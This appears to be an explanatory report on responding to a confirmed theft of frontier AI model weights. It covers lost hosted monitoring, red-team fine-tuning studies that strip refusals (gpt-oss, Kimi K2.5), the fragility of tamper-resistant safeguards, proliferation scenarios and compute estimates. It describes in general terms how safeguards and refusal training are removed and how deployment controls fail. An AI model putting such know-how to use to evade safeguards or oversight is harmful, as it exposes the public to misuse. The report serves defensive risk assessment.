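# Responding to the confirmed theft of frontier AI model weights

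## What a thief gains when model weights are stolen

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with software to run them, they make up a working model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable of their time) secret and sell access to those models over the internet. If the weights are stolen, the developer still has its copy and can keep serving customers, but the thief can run the same model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or enforce its rules.

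A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way a company can reset stolen passwords, because it cannot alter a copy that someone else holds. After a theft, the developer instead has to find out what the thief can now do, repair protections that depended on the weights being secret, warn the people who may face attacks, and look for the stolen model in use. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed, so most of what is known about responding to one comes from related cases, such as leaked models and stolen hacking tools, and from experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

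### The file and the service

Before a language model processes text, a small program called the tokenizer cuts it into short pieces, or tokens, and assigns each one an integer. The model looks up a list of numbers for every token and passes these lists through many layers, each of which multiplies them by its own weights and combines the results. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The weights contain what the model has learned about chemistry, programming or Portuguese. They are easy to carry because a trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

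Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers, and the developer can check both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries helped guide, lists where a company running a model can monitor it and intervene: the hardware, the pattern of a user's requests, the input and output text, the model's internal computations and its written reasoning. When something looks wrong, the company can log the exchange, filter or alter the answer, flag the activity, stop serving the user or shut the system down.

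Hardly any of the developer's safeguards against misuse are part of the weights. The filters are usually classifiers, separate models that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. Account checks and bans are records in the developer's databases, and logs cover only traffic that passes through the developer's servers. A thief can therefore run the model on other machines without these controls.

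A thief also gains a copy of the model that the host cannot withdraw. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the company complied by disabling both models for all customers. However, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the networking company Cisco, kept their access to a preview of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Anthropic could cut off one version or one customer and leave another alone because access still ran through the company.

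Some protection remains in a stolen model, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests and that training changes the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that many safeguards are in the weights or in layers tightly coupled to them, and that a thief would probably be able to remove these and distribute an unrestricted model at scale. Bengio and colleagues describe how people usually remove safeguards from open-weight models, either by training them further on harmful examples or by training that undoes the earlier safety work. The same methods work on stolen models. Some thieves will not need to do this, because a developer holds many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from different stages of training, and an early one may date from before the model learned to refuse anything.

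The thief's copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft. If the developer finds a flaw in the model, it can fix it for all users of its hosted version at once, but the thief can ignore the fix. The thief also gets none of the developer's later improvements and has to do any further training alone.

### What the thief may still lack

Model weights do nothing by themselves. The developer's service includes several other parts, and an intruder may have taken all of them or none.

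| Part | What it does | What the thief loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Carries out the calculation, layer by layer, in the right order and number format | Little, if the model's design resembles a published one; otherwise the thief must reconstruct the design |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the integers the model expects, and back again | Any readable output, until the thief finds or rebuilds it |
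| Agent software | Lets the model run code, use tools and keep notes through a long task | Some performance on long tasks, until the thief adapts a public substitute |
| System prompts | Give the hosted model its standing instructions | Very little, since the thief can write new ones |
| Classifiers | Flag or block dangerous requests and answers | Nothing needed to run the model, though a copy would help in rehearsing attacks on the developer's service |
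| Chips | Hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic | Speed, or the ability to run the model at all |

Lacking the inference code is what is most likely to delay a thief significantly. A checkpoint normally holds large, labelled arrays of numbers, and the labels and dimensions reveal much of the model's design, including the number and width of its layers and whether it splits its work among specialised sub-networks. Some details may still be missing, but a thief who gets one wrong will see garbled or degraded text and know to keep trying.

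What the thief has depends partly on how the copy was made. Someone who copied a whole directory from a machine that was serving customers probably has the code and the tokenizer as well. Someone who reached only a storage system may have just the bare arrays of weights. An insider may need no documentation. It therefore makes sense for the developer to record which parts the thief has, which the thief could replace from public sources, and which remain unaccounted for. This record helps to estimate how soon the model could be running elsewhere. It is a poor reason to withhold a warning, because everything in the table except the chips is software or text that a capable group can write, find a substitute for or steal later.

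### Confirmed theft and three other kinds of loss

For the purposes of the response, a theft is confirmed when the developer concludes that an unauthorised party has a usable copy of the weights. The developer need not make that conclusion public. Stealing a file with half its layers missing, or an encrypted file whose key is safe, is a serious breach but not a confirmed theft, because it does not yet give anyone a working model.

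News reports use the word "theft" more loosely, and three other events often go by the same name.

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, which copies its behaviour but not its weights. The result is a different model, usually an imperfect imitation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a US government warning about six Chinese companies that distilled American models.

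People can gain unauthorised use of a hosted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and limited it to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. A handful of people in a private chat group gained access the same day. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what an earlier leak had revealed about the company's habits. They had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Its statement did not mention weights, and nothing in the account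 suggests that anyone copied them, so the headline's word "leaked" is misleading. The group was using Anthropic's own copy of the model, and Anthropic could cut off their access.

In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the credentials that let a company use a hosted language model and resell the access. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. The charges stop when the victim revokes the credentials.

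Losing source code is different from losing weights. In May 2026, thieves stole about 450 of the French developer Mistral's repositories, the folders where programmers keep code and its history. Such code can show how a company trains and serves its models, and it may contain passwords to other systems, but it does not include a model unless someone has also stored a checkpoint there. For a thief who already has weights, a developer's code could supply the missing parts listed in the table above, so a company that has lost both at different times should consider the two losses together.

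### The public record up to December 2026

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and general news coverage up to 6 December 2026 shows no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. A theft could still have happened without the developer noticing or disclosing it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

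The nearest case so far involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used some of its internal credentials. On 24 October, after a breach at an outside cloud provider, intruders also reached its development machines. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said in a 9 November notice that the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

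It is hard to say how close this incident came to a theft of working weights. The report omits whose models they were and how capable they were. The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the weights as not whole, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes them as unfinished. The difference matters because a fragment of a file may be useless, whereas a checkpoint from halfway through training will often run and can be trained further. Under either reading, the incident is not a confirmed theft of a frontier model.

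The case suggests that the same people, using the same methods, may steal both access and weights. Fireworks linked its breaches to the LLMjacking trade. Intruders looking for credentials to resell also reached customers' models, because the same accounts and machines gave access to both.

### Why plans for correcting a deployed model fall short

Developers have published guidance on what to do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the practice of cybersecurity teams and sorts the possible restrictions into five kinds. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people may use the model, reduce its capabilities (for example, by filtering its outputs or shortening the text it can take in), forbid certain uses, or shut it down. The paper sets out a cycle for applying these restrictions, consisting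 of preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up.

One invented scenario shows how much the scheme depends on owning the servers. A company raises the number of requests that customers may make each hour. Users build agents that can now work without interruption, and some of those agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team notices the press reports and calls an emergency meeting. The company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, and informs its clients and the authorities. Over the next several months it identifies the culprits, tightens its controls and then lifts the limit.

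Suppose instead that the people behind the campaign had their own copy of the weights. The hourly limit would slow down only honest customers. Blocking users would fail because the culprits have no account, and they could ignore a ban on political uses. Even destroying the model and its components, the most drastic option in the framework, would leave the thief with a working copy and the defenders without one. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable", and the same is true of a closed-weight model once it is stolen. Their first recommendation to developers is to keep control over access.

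Parts of the framework still apply after a theft. Deciding in advance who has the authority to act, keeping a list of whom to call, agreeing fallback arrangements with customers and reviewing the incident afterwards are as useful as in any other emergency. The five restrictions also still work on the developer's own service, which may need them more than before because someone who can inspect the weights can look for weaknesses in the hosted version. The framework does not help with the stolen copy. To deal with that, the developer has to work through those who might host the copy, those it might be used against, and those with the legal power to seize machines.

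### The order of the work

The first warning should go out within hours of confirmation, before all the facts are known, because a thief with suitable machines can start using the model immediately. Recipients can begin to prepare from a rough description of which model was stolen, which supporting parts were taken with it, what it could do in the developer's earlier tests, and what is still unknown.

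A warning issued that early will need correcting. Fireworks began notifying customers on 7 October, a day after it discovered the first intrusion, and 林 reports that the company initially said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, it said both had been exposed. The first statement may have been accurate at the time, since a second intrusion followed, and accounts disagree on which of the two exposed the models. Either way, customers who took the statement to mean that their models and datasets were safe were wrong. A first notice is more useful if it states which systems investigators have not yet examined and when the next update will come.

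The same incident also shows a drawback of waiting. According to 杨, Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened, 24 October. Greig reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks' services, says it heard about the incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that intruders might have reached customer data. Notion had disconnected its systems and deleted its data at Fireworks after the first message, and could have done so earlier if it had known.

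Estimating the stolen model's capabilities and changing safeguards take days to weeks. Pre-release test results are a starting point, but many of those tests examine a model that still refuses requests or sits behind filters, and the thief's version may have neither safeguard. Some repairs to the public service cannot wait for new tests, such as replacing a filter that the thief has also copied. Others depend on the results, because a developer can hardly decide which dangerous abilities to guard most closely until it knows which ones the thief has gained.

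Watching for the stolen model has no natural end because the copy does not expire, but the advantage it gives does fade. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the stolen copy adds little to what attackers could do anyway. A year is only a rough guide to how long to keep watching, because the stolen model may keep a lead in one dangerous field long after others have matched its average score, and the thief may have changed it through further training.

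## Testing the stolen model as its thief could use it

A developer whose frontier model is stolen usually has many test results for it already, but it ran most of those tests to decide whether it could safely offer the model on its own service. After the theft, it needs to know what the model can do for someone who runs it without filters, trains away its refusals and perhaps trains it further on a dangerous subject.

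The two questions can have very different answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI was about to release with open weights. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't show how much biology it knew. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further on biology, it beat their rough 20% baseline for human experts.

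The developer may be able to reuse some earlier test results. If it has already tested a "helpful-only" version of the stolen model, one that complies with requests the public version would refuse, and gave it tools and enough time, those scores come close to what a thief would get. Wallace and colleagues used such a version of OpenAI's closed-weight model o3 for comparison. Scores from a version that refuses, or from the hosted service with its filters on, are only a minimum. Sorting existing results this way takes no new experiments, so the developer can do it in time for the first warnings.

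### Which checkpoint the thief has

A test score applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a model can change considerably between checkpoints. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, had two pre-release checkpoints of one model and ran its question-and-answer tests on the more recent one. That checkpoint scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems from virus research. The older checkpoint might score differently. The gpt-oss study used a near-final checkpoint, so its numbers do not exactly match those OpenAI published for the released model.

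If the developer knows which files left its systems, it can identify the stolen checkpoint from its own records. If the logs don't narrow it down to one checkpoint, it makes sense to test the most dangerous candidate first.

| Stolen checkpoint | How it behaves when stolen | What this means for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training as an assistant | Continues text, follows instructions poorly and seldom refuses | Low scores may only reflect poor instruction-following, so testers should train it to follow instructions first |
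| Safety-trained public model | Refuses some requests, but has no outside filters | Existing scores are a minimum; testers should repeat them with refusals removed |
| Helpful-only version for internal tests | Complies at once | Existing scores for this version apply from the first day |
| Unreleased model stronger than the public one | Depends on how far its training had gone | Scores for the public model do not apply, and full tests may not exist |

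A stolen model causes the most trouble if it is unreleased, because the developer may not have finished testing it and outsiders who hear of the theft will tend to judge the danger by the weaker model they know.

### The stages of the new assessment

Once the developer knows which checkpoint was stolen, it can test the ways a thief could use it, starting with those that take the least effort. It tests the weights as stolen, then with refusals removed, then after fine-tuning for each dangerous field, and finally with the tools an agent would use, such as a web browser and a terminal. It compares the results with those of the best open-weight model and records what it could not test.

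Scoring the model after every stage takes more work than scoring only the strongest version, but it shows defenders how long they have. The thief can use an ability already in the stolen file as soon as the model is running, but may need months to gain one that appears only after a million dollars of extra training. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study, asked OpenAI to make a related distinction by reporting refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and recording which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability.

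A test version of the model with its refusals removed and its dangerous skills improved would be worse to lose than the original, and the company making it has just had a break-in. The company should build that version on machines the intruder cannot have reached and delete it when the tests are over. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights from its study.

### What OpenAI found when it fine-tuned gpt-oss

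Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what the most dangerous version of the model might do, because it could not recall the model once it was released. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong engineering skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could not have built a model as good from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss. A capable thief of a frontier model would be in much the same position.

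The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, earns a reward for good results and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. This cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping the model's general abilities.

For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and specialist questions. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added practice at that, but it still fell short of the experts. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but seldom write down, and lower than o3 on the other main biology tests. In a separate set of tests with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model,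 with browsing. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are practice puzzles where the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The model had a terminal and a browser, and the researchers blocked sites with solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Without hints, every model scored 0%.

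The gain was small for several reasons. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and what it found helped in only 4% of cases. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on general agent skills, which left little for the extra training to improve. A thief who steals a checkpoint from before the agent training might gain much more from the same effort.

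The researchers also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for a lack of skill. By their calculation, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would deter an intruder trying to stay hidden on someone else's network, but it would matter much less to a well-funded group searching a copy of some software on its own machines. Tests of a stolen model should therefore report success over many attempts as well as on the first.

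### Why the reassuring result does not transfer

OpenAI classes a model as "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these three already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The 2026 conference version of the paper describes the net new harm from the release as limited.

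That conclusion relied on a comparison with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If even a version of gpt-oss altered for misuse was weaker than o3, it was probably below High too. When the stolen model is the best in the world, its developer has no stronger model to compare it with. The developer has to measure the danger directly, and may find that the model had crossed the threshold before anyone altered it.

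The study also had limits that would apply to a test after a theft. The training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The agent software was simple, and earlier research had found that more elaborate designs do better. The researchers did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models without fine-tuning those models or giving them the same tools, so gpt-oss may have looked more dangerous relative to them than it was.

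OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share or explain them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, though METR says its conclusions did not change as a result. An outside reviewer would be even more valuable after a theft, when the company has strong commercial reasons to find that the loss is tolerable. The company would find it harder to change its criteria for what counts as dangerous to suit the results if it set them beforehand and showed them to the reviewer.

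### Tests from 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The newer evidence comes from outsiders who tested models after release.

In April 2026, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Kimi K2.5's abilities in fields with both peaceful and harmful uses were similar to those of two closed-weight models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Kimi K2.5: Frontier Power, Scarce Safeguards*, one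 tester cut the model's refusal rate from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and the model kept its core abilities.

This is a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker, but the two sums covered different work. The few hundred dollars gave access to knowledge Kimi K2.5 already had. OpenAI's budget also covered trying to teach gpt-oss new skills, which hardly worked in cybersecurity. For a stolen frontier model, the cheaper step is probably more important, because the model already contains the dangerous knowledge. The developer should assume that refusals will delay a competent thief by days at most.

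A lower refusal rate is not enough to show that a model is dangerous, because the model can comply and give wrong answers. A 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines uplift as what the model provides beyond what a person could put together from ordinary public sources. By that definition, wrong answers give no uplift, however confident they sound. The assessment therefore needs specialists to mark the answers, as well as a count of the requests the model accepts.

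In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested Moonshot's next model on a simulated network attack that ends with the theft of data. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 steps of the attack. GLM-5.2, which in June had been the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. In earlier tests, four closed-weight models had completed the attack, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

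These figures measure hacking ability and provide little evidence about the effect of malicious fine-tuning, but they give context for the gpt-oss study. In August 2025, no model that OpenAI tested could get through its simulated networks unaided. Within a year, several models could complete an attack from beginning to end on a different network. The institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small and weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

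They also show how the comparison with open-weight models would work. A leading American model stolen that July would have got 11.5 steps further on average than the best model anyone could download. The practical gap was probably wider than that number suggests, since the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The developer should repeat the comparison after every strong open-weight release, because each one makes the previous result out of date.

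The absolute score also matters. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little to the one before. Likewise, a stolen model that is barely better than a dangerous public one is still dangerous, even though the theft has added little.

### Safeguards that remain in the weights

The developer can lower its estimate of the danger if the weights contain a protection that would survive the thief's attempts to remove it. Refusal training would not, because it changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little further training undoes it. Researchers have looked for more durable protections in the choice of training data and in training methods meant to make later changes harder.

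O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject is hard to teach later. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Before training, they used a list of key terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The strictest filter removed every document that contained enough of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. Another filter used a classifier to keep some flagged but harmless documents in the later part of the training data. The filtered models knew far less about the subject but did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

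The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

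Filtered models could still use dangerous information to answer questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is a fair point for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, where a model might gather and combine material from hundreds of papers. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of how much prior ignorance would hold back a large model on such a project.

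Filtering may also work less well in a frontier model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed-weight model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving some datasets is much milder than removing a whole subject, so the two studies do not contradict each other. For biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases.

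Data filtering helps after a theft only if the developer did it before training the stolen checkpoint. The developer should look up what it removed from that checkpoint's training data, then test how much further training it takes to bring that knowledge back.

Training against tampering has a weaker record. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) exposed a model to simulated fine-tuning attacks to train it to withstand them. They tested the method against 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, by default for 500 steps. It withstood many of them but was less reliable against some types that the training had not covered. Later tests by other researchers found that the method held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

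Casper and colleagues write that developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best safeguards survive only several hundred steps when others attack them. Studies also use different attacks and measures of success, so their claims are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of tests, and has applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Until such tests are routine, it would be unwise to rely on a safeguard that only its developer has attacked.

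Even 10,000 steps would require relatively little computing. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues took their biology documents from a larger collection of relatively harmless texts and test questions, which cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that gathering good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. How much this would slow an attacker is still unknown.

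### Whether real thieves have the skill

This may overstate the danger, because OpenAI's researchers had some of the best training software in the world and most criminals do not. Bengio and colleagues agree that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but remain concerned about highly motivated attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

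The objection has some force, but less for a stolen model than for one that anyone can download. The people who get hold of a frontier developer's weights may work for a government or be insiders who trained models for a living. A criminal gang that is good at breaking into networks might know nothing about machine learning, but it can hire someone who does or sell the weights to a buyer with a better team. Only one group needs the skill because, as Tse and colleagues observe, once someone has made a harmful version of a model, they can pass it on to many others.

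Other AI models can also supply some of the expertise a thief lacks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language models helping people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. It treats data filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers, not to stop them. A stolen frontier model may also be very good at programming, so the thief could use it for this work too.

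Skill in the dangerous field is harder to replace. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A novice may also be unable to tell a sound laboratory protocol from a plausible but flawed one, and testing a protocol takes equipment and time. In cybersecurity, an attacker can often see immediately whether a break-in worked. The objection therefore justifies more caution about worst-case results in biology than in hacking, where an unskilled thief can keep trying until something succeeds.

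The developer can report what the model does as stolen, after a few hundred dollars of work, and after the most determined effort the testers could make, rather than assuming one kind of thief. A hospital deciding whether to bring forward a software update can use the first two results, while a government planning for a hostile state will want the third. Readers may dismiss the worst case as unrealistic if they see nothing else, and the cheapest case alone would leave them unprepared for a strong opponent.

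### Recording what remains untested

Testing can show only the minimum that the stolen model can do, however thorough the work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues describe their attacks as a lower bound, because somebody else may find a better attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research needs, says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously when attackers can alter a model. Testers who report that the model "cannot" do something should therefore state how hard they tried, including how much computing they used, how many attempts they allowed and which tools they gave the model.

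It should also name the subjects they left out. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because it thought the model was far from dangerous in that area. A company that has lost a much stronger model cannot assume the same. METR was not asked to consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had specified. A stolen model could well end up with such an attacker, for example a biology company that retrains it heavily and then publishes the result.

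The developer will have to accept some of these omissions because time is short. METR's suggestions to OpenAI had to be feasible within 14 business days, and after a theft a developer may have to advise others even sooner. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need a wider margin of safety than hosted ones because no later control can make up for an error in the estimate. A stolen model needs the same margin, so if it scores just below the danger threshold after a hurried week of fine-tuning, the developer should plan as though it had scored above it.

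## Who can run the stolen model and how far it may spread

Tests can show what the stolen model does, but defenders also need to know who might use it against them. The developer will have much less evidence about who has the model, because a thief can make more copies without accessing the developer's systems again.

A capability has proliferated when defenders must assume that hostile groups have it without the developer's limits. After a confirmed theft, defenders can safely assume this only of the thief. Whether to assume it of others is a planning judgement that can differ between defenders. A foreign ministry should act as though a hostile state is already using the model. A small hospital might keep its usual software update schedule if only one intelligence service has the model, but should update faster if ransomware gangs have it.

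### Four cases

| Who has the model | Likely uses | What outsiders may notice | Reasons to keep quiet or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, in secret | Spying, finding software flaws, AI research | Almost nothing, except perhaps unusually fast or skilful attacks | Publicity would warn targets, help rivals and invite retaliation |
| A state and some of its companies | The same, plus commercial products and training data for other models | A sudden improvement in a company's models, familiar answers, staff who talk | Companies want the profits but fear sanctions and lawsuits, so they hide where the model came from |
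| Criminals who sell it | Ransomware, fraud, extortion of the developer | Advertisements, sample outputs, ransom demands | Sellers need buyers to hear of it, but the price collapses if the file gets out |
| Anyone, after someone posts it publicly | All of the above, plus research and defence | The file itself, and altered versions of it | Politics, revenge, a failed ransom demand, or a wish to hide who stole it |

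The first case is the hardest to observe, and a state with good AI of its own could still be the thief. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting AI data centres, argued in the talk *Security* that even if China caught up with American developers, other states with strong hacking abilities would still have reasons to attack those developers. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology. Their testimony is evidence of motive and opportunity, but it does not show that China has any developer's weights.

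Sharing the model with companies makes the secret harder to keep, since every company adds engineers who might talk, change jobs or copy the file. A company can partly hide the model's origin by distilling it and selling the new model, which contains none of the stolen weights.

Criminals can either sell the file or sell access to a copy they run. Anyone who buys the file can resell it, so only the first sale may bring a high price. Selling access brings in money repeatedly, but it requires servers that police can find. Saxe (2026), in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an existing criminal economy that includes payment services, markets for hacking tools, and people who sell access to hacked networks. Saxe expects privately run AI agents to help at many stages of this work, breaking into networks and spreading through them while a few people supervise. A stolen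 model would therefore reach people who already know how to make money from it.

Posting the weights publicly adds the most users and the least skilled ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, security researchers worried that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to obtain. Posting also helps protect the thief, because using the model no longer makes someone a suspect once thousands of people have downloaded it.

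### Evidence that would change the estimate

The cases can overlap, for example when an employee of the state that stole the model sells a copy on the side. The number of holders can easily grow but seldom shrinks, so the developer should require much stronger evidence to lower its estimate of that number than to raise it.

If a secret state programme began sharing the stolen model with companies, their products would probably show it. It would be suspicious if a company's model improved sharply without a matching increase in computing power or staff, especially if several companies in the same country improved together. Answers that resemble the stolen model's are weaker evidence, because distilling the hosted model would also produce them.

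An advertisement for the model suggests that criminals have it, but the seller may be offering a fake, or access to the developer's own service through stolen credentials. A sample that only someone with the weights could produce, such as an exact stretch of numbers from the file, would confirm the theft reached the seller. A public posting is the easiest to confirm because the developer can download the file and compare it with its own.

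The lack of any advertisement for the stolen model is also evidence about who has it, but weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that a state is hiding the model and that criminals plan to sell it. Suppose also that criminals would advertise it within a month 60% of the time and a state never would. After a month without an advertisement, the chance that criminals have the model falls from 50% to about 29%, which is still far too high for a hospital to ignore. The developer also can't tell from the silence whether a state is using the model in secret or has not yet got it to run.

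### How many copies a given set of chips can run

To run a model at a useful speed, the thief normally has to fit all its weights into the memory of AI chips. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 2 terabytes. Sixteen chips with 141 gigabytes each hold 2.26 terabytes, enough for one copy, so a thief with 10,000 such chips could run at most 625 copies.

That leaves only 256 gigabytes per copy for working memory, which holds the model's intermediate results for each conversation or task in progress. How much memory each one needs depends on the model's design and the length of the text. If each long task needs 10 gigabytes, one copy can handle 25 at once. The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements.

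| Arrangement | Chips per copy | Copies on 10,000 chips | Long tasks at once, all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight, 141 GB chips | 16 | 625 | 15,625 |
| The same, with more room for working memory | 24 | 416 | 57,408 |
| Four bits (half a byte) per weight | 8 | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| Four bits per weight, on 16 chips | 16 | 625 | 78,125 |
| One byte per weight, older 80 GB chips | 32 | 312 | 17,472 |

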